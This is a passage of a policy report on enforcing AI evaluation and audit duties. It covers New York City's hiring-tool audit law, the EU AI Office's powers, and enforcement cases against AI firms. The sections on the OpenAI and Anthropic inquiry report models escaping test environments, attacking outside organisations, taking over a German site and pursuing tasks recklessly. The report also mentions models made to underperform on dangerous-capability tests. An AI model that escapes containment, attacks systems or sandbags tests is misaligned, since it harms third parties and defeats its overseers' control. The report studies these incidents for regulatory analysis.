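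Arslan's results also support using separate auditors. A single agent that checked its own work flagged well under 1% of its decisions, while separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the rule they were checking. An agent that so rarely flags its own decisions isn't much of a check on them, although some of the separate auditors' flags may have been wrong.

### Which evaluation duties a regulator can enforce

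A duty to give access is the easiest to enforce because the regulator triggers it by making a request, and a refusal is itself a breach. The law would need to list what the company must provide, such as a test account, logs, internal test results and interviews with named staff. It should also set a deadline and require the test account to use the same version and settings as customers' accounts. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can, which would make refusal less attractive to a company with something to hide.

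A duty to run named tests is nearly as enforceable, provided the law or a standard specifies the cases, the settings and the number of runs. An inspector can ask for the original outputs and rerun a sample of the tests. Article 55 of the AI Act requires evaluation but doesn't name the tests, so compliance is easier to dispute. But developers can train a model to do well on a published test, so a regulator could publish the method, keep the questions secret and replace them regularly.

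A duty to report results is harder to enforce because a company can leave out the bad ones. If a model has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck, a company that runs the test 20 times has an 88% chance of passing at least once, and it could report only that run. The law could require companies to register each test before they start and report every attempt. An auditor could then compare the reports with computing records, as an inspector can compare the CV tool's log with the laboratory's bill. This check is weaker when the laboratory runs the tests on its own machines and keeps its own records.

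A duty to reach a set score is the hardest of these duties to enforce fairly. If a law required the CV tool to extract qualifications correctly from 95% of 400 test CVs, a tool with a true accuracy of exactly 95% would fail more than 40% of the time. The score would also depend on how the law treated repeated runs. If the minimum were 90% on Kelly and colleagues' test, all five leading models would pass on a single try, but their average would fall below the minimum if the law required consistency across repeated runs.

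Those problems are manageable for a narrow task with agreed answers, such as extracting qualifications. The regulator can use more cases, specify the number of runs and allow a margin for chance. For a general-purpose model, the regulator would first have to decide which failures count and how many are acceptable. In tests of dangerous abilities, such as knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, a high score is bad, so a company required to score below a limit would have a reason to make its model do badly on the test.

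## Studies of New York City's audit requirement for hiring tools

Since July 2023, employers in New York City that rely on automated hiring tools have had to obtain a yearly bias audit and publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction to require such audits of commercial systems. Researchers have therefore had time to study how employers respond to an audit duty on deployers and how well a city agency enforces it.

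### What Local Law 144 requires

Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and the rules that implement it, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion in the city must:

- have an audit, no more than a year old, in which an independent auditor tested the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity
- publish a summary of the results on its website, with the date it began using the tool
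- tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess

The notice must also explain how to request an alternative selection process, if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

These duties fall on employers and employment agencies. A New York employer that used the CV tool would need an audit, but the software firm and the laboratory would have no obligations to the city. In practice, the software firm might arrange one audit for many customers, which the rules allow as long as each customer that has already used the tool gives the auditor its own data.

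The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gave the CV tool's score a weight of 40% and two other criteria 30% each would be covered, but an employer using the same software on similar applicants would not be covered if it gave the score 30% and the other criteria 35% each.

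The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which is $1,500 a day. They consider the law unclear about how to count violations, and the total could be higher if the city also fined an employer for each applicant it failed to notify.

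### The impact ratio

An auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who go forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is:

0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

American regulators have long used a "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The tool in the example only just satisfies this rule. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) stress in *Auditing the Audits* that it is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination.

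Local Law 144 requires audits to calculate impact ratios but sets no passing score. In an example published with the city's rules, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so the figure is weak evidence, but Local Law 144 would allow the employer to keep using the tool even if there were many more. Other discrimination laws would still apply, and a rejected applicant could use the published figure in a lawsuit.

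The ratio also depends on who is in the data. Suppose another 50 people applied without recording their sex, and the tool selected 10 of them. The auditor leaves them out and reports 0.8. These are some of the results that full records might have given:

| Who the 50 applicants were | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so left out | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 |
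| All women | 50 of 100 | 50 of 150 | 0.67 |
| All men | 60 of 150 | 40 of 100 | 1.00 |
| The 10 selected were men, the 40 rejected were women | 60 of 110 | 40 of 140 | 0.52 |
| The 10 selected were women, the 40 rejected were men | 50 of 140 | 50 of 110 | 1.27 |

The same published figure could therefore come from a tool that strongly favours men or from one that favours women. The rules require the auditor to state how many applicants had unknown characteristics, but not how many of those the tool selected.

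For tools that give scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers rarely use the median as the cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and half of each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview.

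An audit of the CV tool could also miss the career-break problem, because the calculations the law requires don't cover parenthood. Some of the effect might appear as a difference between women and men, if more women than men in the sample had taken time off. The required calculations also leave out disability, age and pregnancy.

### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested whether a job applicant could find the required documents. They randomly sampled 391 employers from a list made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched those employers' websites and their profiles on two job sites, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

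| Employers | Number | Published an audit report | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. It is tempting to conclude that about 95% of the sample broke the law, but the study can't support that. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no documents and can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or never fell under it. They list seven possible explanations. The employer may:

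- not use such a tool
- not know about the law
- have decided that its tool is outside the law
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit but keep it private
- send its notices by post or email
- have put the documents somewhere hard to find

Some of these are clear breaches, such as keeping the audit of a covered tool private, but sending notices by email is legal. An employer that decides the law doesn't cover its tool is in breach only if it is wrong, and to check that, an outsider would need to know how its recruiters weigh the tool's score. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

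The sample is weighted towards professional jobs, and the students searched only a few months after the law took effect. They also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't have seen notices that employers send only to applicants. These limits affect the exact figures more than the underlying problem, which is that the duty begins when an employer gives a score enough weight, and that change isn't visible outside the hiring department.

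One employer told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs because of the law. The law changed that employer's behaviour, but this doesn't show that the people who read the CVs instead treated applicants more fairly.

### Audits that employers keep private

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Either the tools are mostly fair by this measure, or employers with bad results tend not to publish them.

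Auditors' own accounts support the second explanation. Groves and colleagues interviewed people in the audit industry for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024). According to Wright and colleagues, interviewees said that many, and possibly most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors have an interest in making their services seem necessary, and the interviews don't give a rate, but these auditors have seen results that other researchers can't. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas. The employer didn't answer their questions, and it may simply have stopped using the tool.

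Employers have good reason to hide a poor audit result. Publishing a ratio of 0.7 could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant build a discrimination case, which might cost the employer far more than the city's fines. An employer that keeps the audit private risks a fine only if the city finds out that it uses a covered tool.

According to Gerchick and colleagues' account of the same study, interviewees also said that auditors often struggled to get the data they thought they needed. They worried that the law was so open to interpretation that a dishonest firm could pick favourable data and still claim to comply.

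### What 116 published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city had no public register and employers put the documents in different places. Some employers also replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering a particular tool and type of job. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

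At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the earlier study were that low, but much of the difference could come from counting audits instead of ratios. A full audit in the city's format has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, the earlier study's rate, about 42% of audits would contain at least one. Ratios within an audit aren't independent, and the two samples differ. Still, one low ratio among 23 is much weaker evidence of discrimination than it sounds. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women overall.

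Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much this could change the results by assuming that all these applicants belonged to one group and that the tool had selected either all of them or none. In the earlier example, the women's ratio could then be anywhere between 0.53 and 1.2. In the real audits, 70% of the reported figures could have been below 0.8 under these assumptions.

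They accept that this extreme case is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the share fell to 28%. Both figures measure how many of the reassuring results depend on the missing applicants' sex and race, which the auditor didn't know. They don't estimate how many tools discriminate.

The rules normally require "historical data" from real use of the tool. An auditor may use other "test data" only when there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit, and must explain how the test data was produced. Three quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers couldn't identify the type in the other 9%. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the scores contained no information about the tool. In another case, the test data gave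 every group exactly the same selection rate.

Historical data could be uninformative too, because the rules let auditors pool records from several employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools made by the video-interview company HireVue, and those reports seemed to share some results. Pooling gives an auditor larger groups to compare. But employers choose different cut-offs, so an average across companies can hide the results of an employer that sets its cut-off where the tool does the most harm. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

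Many reports also lacked basic facts. The researchers couldn't find the date of first use, which the law requires, for 86% of the audits, or the type of job for 62%. They found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have ignored the yearly deadline or stopped using the tool, so this is also null compliance.

Some companies still made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit apparently didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor issued "pass" verdicts on tools for which most applicants' demographic data was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

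### The State Comptroller's check on the city

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, a general consumer and labour agency, enforces the law. In *Force-fed Products, Open Captioning in Motion Picture Theaters* (2022), the department set fines for hiring-tool violations alongside fines for selling foie gras and failing to caption films in cinemas. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the commissioner at the time told the City Council that her department was not expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to fill that gap.

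New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department had found one problem in the published bias audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches in the same audits.

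Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the possible breaches concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted their results. They also write that the department had made little use of its own formal investigation procedures or of the city's technology office, which could have advised on technical questions. Both work for DCI Consulting, which audits hiring tools and produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample.

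The 17 are possible breaches that nobody has proved, and one company could account for several. If all of them were real, the department had detected about 6%. That figure would still overstate the department's chance of catching an employer that hides a breach, because it took the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore excluded employers that had published nothing.

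The department depended mainly on complaints and received almost none. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, puts the total at two in two years. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and only three reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

A better hotline would help, but probably not much, because applicants who never received a notice have no obvious reason to suspect that a tool ranked them. Even applicants who do suspect it can't find out how much weight the employer gave the tool's score.

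The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. Its claim about non-compliance is weak, since a department that waits for complaints would have little evidence either way. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints, technical advice, and interviews and demonstrations of tools during investigations. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate all the possible breaches the Comptroller had identified.

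Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement, which the department rarely attempts. The Comptroller's reading seems more likely, because the department defended itself by citing its resources rather than a lack of authority.

### Changes in 2026

Sam Levine, who previously ran the consumer protection bureau of the US Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city has given the department more money and staff, and that the department has a new division for research and data analysis. Algorithmic decision-making is one of Levine's early priorities, and the law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department asks. Levine's AI strategy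 emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, an October report in the local newspaper The Chief.

These changes address the shortage of staff and expertise that Mayuga described, but they don't make it easier to see employers' decisions about whether the law covers their tools. Levine could address this by reversing the earlier refusal to look for breaches without a complaint, for example by asking a sample of large employers which tools they use and how they weigh the scores.

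The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect the city's own employees. It doesn't change private employers' duties under Local Law 144.

### Faults in the law and problems any audit would face

Some of the failures come from choices that legislators could reverse. Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. The law would then cover both employers in the 30% and 40% example. The AI Act's high-risk rules take the same approach to hiring tools that profile people.

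Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, and that old audits stay public in a standard format. A register would have saved the researchers hundreds of hours and would let the city detect missed yearly audits automatically. To find employers that never registered, the city would need to compare the register with another record, such as a software vendor's customer list. Wright and colleagues point out that the city has little power over vendors based elsewhere. The city could still ask local employers for their software contracts.

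A passing score would attach consequences to the audit, and Wright and colleagues suggest setting one even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. But with any required score, a tool could fail by chance when a group is small. One group in the city's example of a CV-screening audit has only 24 men. A tool that selects half of every group in the long run would still select fewer than 40% of 24 men about 15% of the time, which would put their ratio below 0.8 when compared with a group selected at exactly 50%. With 23 ratios to pass, many fair tools would fail at least one. The law could instead treat a low ratio as a reason to investigate.

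Other difficulties would remain under a much better law. Applicants can decline to state their race or sex, and may have good reasons to. An auditor can report the range of possible results, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend, but can't recover the missing answers. Auditors also need data that vendors hold and employers can't hand over. Most hiring involves several tools and people. An audit of a CV-screening tool could find equal selection rates for men and women even if a later video interview or the recruiter rejects most of the women the tool selected.

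A law that makes companies publish evidence against themselves also gives them a reason not to look for it. Legislators could protect employers from lawsuits based on the audits they publish. This would probably make the reports more honest, but the applicants the law is supposed to help would lose useful evidence. Letting only the regulator see the full results would be a reasonable compromise if the regulator had enough staff to read them.

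The EU's Digital Services Act handles coverage much better than New York's law. Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates each service by name, so a company can't avoid the audit by deciding that it isn't covered. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and a company that gets anything less than a fully positive opinion has a month to explain in writing how it will respond. Companies must publish the reports, though they can remove confidential information. They also choose and pay their auditors, a weakness the Act shares with New York's law.

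Designation is practical because the Commission only has to name a few dozen services. New York couldn't designate every employer that uses a hiring tool, but it might be able to designate the tools, since Gerchick and colleagues found only 22 vendors behind all 44 reports. The city could publish a list of tools it presumes are covered, and an employer using one would have to show why it didn't need an audit.

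## Enforcement actions against AI companies, 2023 to 2026

New York City's department waited for complaints from applicants who rarely knew a tool had ranked them. Most authorities that have acted against AI companies since 2023 could find cases more easily, because the company had reported an incident, people had noticed the harm, or the product was on sale to the public.

| Authority and company | Stage | Evidence | Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
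|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office: OpenAI and Anthropic | Internal testing | The companies' own disclosures and replies | Requests for information | Officials assessing the replies |
| US Commerce Department: Anthropic | Release | No proof of a breach needed | Withdrawal of two models | Models back since July |
| US Federal Trade Commission: Rite Aid | Use | Thousands of false matches in shops | Five-year ban, deletion of images and models | Company closed its shops in 2025 |
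| Italian data protection authority: OpenAI | Training and release | A data leak and the company's answers | Temporary halt, later a €15 million fine | Fine annulled by a court |
| Eight US state attorneys general: OpenAI | Release and use | Safety claims and alleged harm to users | Lawsuits | Undecided |

### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules themselves began to apply. Four articles of the AI Act set out what it can do:

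- Article 91: ask a provider for its documentation and any other information necessary to judge compliance
- Article 92: evaluate the model itself, when that information isn't enough or when officials need to investigate a systemic risk
- Article 93: require a provider to comply, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model
- Article 101: fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

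Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, stresses that the Commission can fine a company simply for refusing an information request. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a more gradual procedure, in which a company that ignores one request receives a second and risks a fine if it ignores that too. Either way, officials need only the request, the deadline and the missing answer to prove the breach, and don't have to judge whether the model is safe.

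The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. When the Commission decides to evaluate a model, it can demand up to the same access as the provider's own employees have to the weights, the source code and the computers that run the model. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's internal state during a test. Outside auditors have mostly lacked this white-box access.

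The Commission may require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This prevents the company from learning the test questions and preparing for them. It also removes a record that could help settle a later dispute about how officials ran the test, so the officials will need to keep good records of their own.

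The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with a provider during at least the previous 12 months. The regulation doesn't automatically disqualify experts who have worked for a laboratory, which is probably sensible in such a small field.

A case that may end in a fine proceeds as follows:

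1. The Commission gathers information and may evaluate the model. It can do both before it opens formal proceedings.
2. It opens proceedings and, if it finds a likely breach, sends the provider its preliminary findings.
3. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents that the findings mention, without other parties' business secrets. A few named outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole file.
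4. The Commission imposes a fine or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case if, for example, the company supplied misleading information.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the initial evidence points to a breach, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before the second step.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct was continuing, the five years run from the date it ended. Each formal step, such as an information request, restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years in total. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* lists 10 August 2026 as the date these procedures took effect.

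### What the first requests asked

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. He describes supervision before that date as very cooperative. He takes the requests to mean that the office now expects companies to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk, written the documentation, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

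Two days later Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests to Euractiv. She didn't name the recipients but said they included developers of the most advanced models. The office had left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them. The questions to the leading developers concerned:

- security, including how they protect their models and buildings so that neither people nor an AI system can steal a model
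- outside evaluators, including how much access they get and what the developer does with their safety recommendations
- monitoring, meaning how the developer watches what people do with a model after release

A company's written answers are much better evidence about outside evaluators' access and monitoring programmes than about security controls. Officials can easily check what a company says about access, because an outside evaluator has its own copy of the contract and remembers what it could test. For monitoring, they could ask to see the alerts and account suspensions that the programme produced. But nobody knows whether security controls work until an attacker or an inspector tries to breach them.

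The office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The duty to publish a summary concerns training, but a regulator can easily enforce it because the summary must be public once the model is on the market, so anyone can see if it is missing. Checking whether a published summary is accurate would take far more work.

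### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the European Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. At that point the Commission had no power to compel them to answer.

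Another incident followed in September. *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*, an AFP article in the Deccan Chronicle, quotes a Commission spokesman confirming that officials had received an incident report and were looking into it. The duty to report seems to have worked as legislators intended, although the regulator learned of the incident from a report rather than through its own monitoring.

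The inquiry became public in October. On the 9th, Virkkunen told the AI Act's Scientific Panel of outside experts that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One subject was whether those models run in environments they can't break out of. In Dublin on the 14th, she said that the AI Office "has started enforcing these rules" and again listed security, external evaluation and monitoring. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports both speeches and notes that she named no company in Dublin.

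Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) had already reported on 12 October that the Commission was demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about the risks of AI models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on the day of the Dublin speech, gave more detail. As Constantin relays its account, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient before sending formal requests. Virkkunen's list of subjects closely matches the general requests of August, so her speeches alone wouldn't establish that the office was investigating these two companies in particular.

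Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a November report in which a spokesperson confirmed that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what each company had changed in its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

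Formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report of 4 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays that report and the Commission's more cautious reply that it had only requested information and was still assessing the answers.

### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

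Both of the summer's break-ins happened during tests, and the AI Act excludes most research, testing and development before release. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the New York Times called them a murky area for enforcement. The argument for the companies is that no customer was using the models in these tests, so the event that triggers many of the Act's duties had not happened.

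One answer the Commission could give is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that breaks into a real company's systems is acting in the real world. But the Act uses "testing in real-world conditions" for tests that a company plans to run outside the laboratory, and an escape from a closed environment doesn't fit that definition well.

If a company tested a model that was already on sale in the EU, the exemption for testing before release wouldn't obviously apply, and the exemption for pure scientific research would be hard to claim. Officials can establish each model's release date without a technical investigation.

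The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also support its case. In them, the Commission treats a model's life cycle as beginning with the main training run and expects providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks throughout that cycle. A company could reply that the guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation of the law, and a court could agree.

Stanciuc reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This may be the Commission's best route if it uses the break-in as evidence about the company's general precautions, even if the research itself is exempt. Both laboratories sell models that must have a risk assessment, and loss of control is one of the four risks that signatories to the Code of Practice agreed to examine. If a company's assessment treated an escape as very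 unlikely and its own agents then escaped, officials have good reason to question the rest of the assessment.

The companies would still have a defence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that a misconfiguration had connected its tests to the internet while the models were told they were in a simulation. A faulty test set-up is weak evidence about the safety of the product customers use. However, Anthropic judged that the models had also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, a fault in the models that could matter after release too.

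Timing is a further difficulty, because both companies' first incidents were public by 31 July, two days before the Commission could impose fines. The duties already applied, but a company could argue that Article 101 doesn't cover conduct from before it took effect. The Commission could avoid that dispute by relying on a failure that continued into August, such as leaving a risk assessment uncorrected.

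The question about where the EU was affected also has a legal purpose, because the Act addresses systemic risks with a significant impact on the EU market. A break-in at an American company by an American company's unreleased model would be a weak basis for a European fine, but the German website gives the Commission a clearer link to Europe.

For a product already in use, the Commission can also use the Digital Services Act. It has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Act, so the service must undergo a yearly independent audit. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher whose analysis Uuk summarises, sees the Act as the main law for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, such as risks to minors and elections. The Act doesn't regulate how OpenAI builds or trains its models, so it wouldn't settle the dispute over testing.

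### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The US government removed models from the market much faster and without a law on AI safety. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, 19 days later. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Export controls let the department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or, in some cases, gives a foreign national access to it within the country. A company that serves customers in many countries over the internet may struggle to meet this requirement without taking the product down.

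These controls also require much less proof than a fine does. The department can base its decision on what may happen if the technology reaches the wrong people, without showing that a company broke a rule. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions. By contrast, the European Commission needs evidence of a breach even for an emergency order, and a provider can challenge its decisions in court.

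In the same month, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

That description seems fair. A developer may be free to refuse an early examination, but it has seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market, so refusing is risky. Under an ordinary licensing system, developers would at least know what to submit, what standard to meet and how to appeal. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

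The enforcement action did well on three of the four conditions. Anthropic was easy to reach, the models were publicly available and the sanction worked. But there was no published duty that the company could have followed and outsiders could have checked. A regulator with this power can stop a harmless release as well as a dangerous one, and the public would have trouble telling which it had stopped.

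### Rite Aid and orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted against AI under a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid concerned the company's use of a tool that other companies had built. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. When the system matched a customer to a stored picture, it alerted staff, who might follow or search the customer or call the police.

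According to the FTC's complaint of December 2023, the system produced thousands of false matches. In one five-day period, a single stored picture triggered more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops, in cities as far apart as New York and Seattle. Staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. The FTC also alleged that false matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas.

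Most of the FTC's complaint was about ordinary management failures. Rite Aid didn't test the system's accuracy before using it, stored blurry pictures, trained staff poorly and didn't track how often the alerts were wrong. An investigator can establish each of these failures from a company's records, or from the lack of them, without access to the developer's model. A retailer could have fixed most of them without knowing how the algorithm worked.

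Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled. It agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years, and to delete the pictures and any models or algorithms it had developed from them. It also had to tell other companies that had received the pictures to delete them. The settlement included no fine. Rite Aid had already stopped using the system and was in bankruptcy, and it closed its last shops in 2025, so the ban had little effect on its conduct. Other retailers could still read the order as a guide to what the FTC considered careless.

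The FTC had ordered companies to delete models before the Rite Aid case. In 2021 it found that Everalbum, a photo storage company, had kept the pictures of people who had closed their accounts and had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the pictures and the algorithms it had built with them. In 2023 Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete models derived from customers' videos that its staff had wrongly viewed.

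These orders cover training, but the FTC only had to show that the company had used data it had no right to use, or had misled the people who supplied it. Privacy notices, account settings and deletion requests provide the evidence. The FTC never had to decide whether anyone had trained a model safely. A legislature that wants an enforceable duty at the training stage may therefore do better with rules about data than with rules about a model's behaviour.

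The FTC can't easily confirm that a company has obeyed an order to delete a model, because it relies largely on the company's own written report and a copy is easy to keep. Deletion is also a much harsher remedy for a large general-purpose model than for a small face-matching one. If a laboratory had misused one collection of photographs among thousands of sources, deleting the whole model would destroy years of work over a small part of its data, and a court might call that excessive. Once a laboratory has published a model's weights, an order can't remove the copies that other people hold.

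A change of government can also undo the FTC's work. In 2024 the agency ordered Rytr, whose writing tool could produce detailed fake customer reviews, to stop offering that service. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the order and concluded that the original complaint had not met the legal requirements. The dispute was much like the one over regulating use, because the FTC had pursued the company that supplied the tool rather than the people who posted fake reviews.

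### Italy's case against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority tried to apply privacy law to the training of a general-purpose model. In March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, soon after a fault in ChatGPT had exposed some users' details to others. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about a month later, after adding a clearer privacy notice, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check.

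The authority continued to investigate and in December 2024 announced a fine of €15 million. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first establishing a proper legal basis and had not given users enough information. It also found that the company had failed to report the leak to the authority and had no way to check users' ages. The authority ordered a six-month public information campaign as well. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026.

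The early order therefore achieved more than the fine. OpenAI changed the product within weeks because it wanted Italian users back. The fine took 21 months to prepare and was annulled 15 months later. The annulment doesn't let every company train on personal data as it likes, and other European authorities can still apply the same law. It does show why the right to reply and the access to documents in the AI Office's procedures matter, because a court can overturn a regulator's quick decision several years later.

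OpenAI set up its European base in Ireland during the investigation, so the Italian authority referred any continuing breaches to the Irish regulator. The AI Act avoids such transfers for general-purpose models by making one body, the AI Office, responsible for them across the EU.

### The states' lawsuits

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had already sued in June. Tech Policy Press, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), reports that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

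To argue that OpenAI's safety statements were misleading, the states can compare the company's recorded statements with what it knew at the time. If internal tests had shown that the chatbot often failed in long conversations with distressed teenagers, a public promise of safety would be much harder to defend. The lawsuits may give the states access to such tests, which customers never see.

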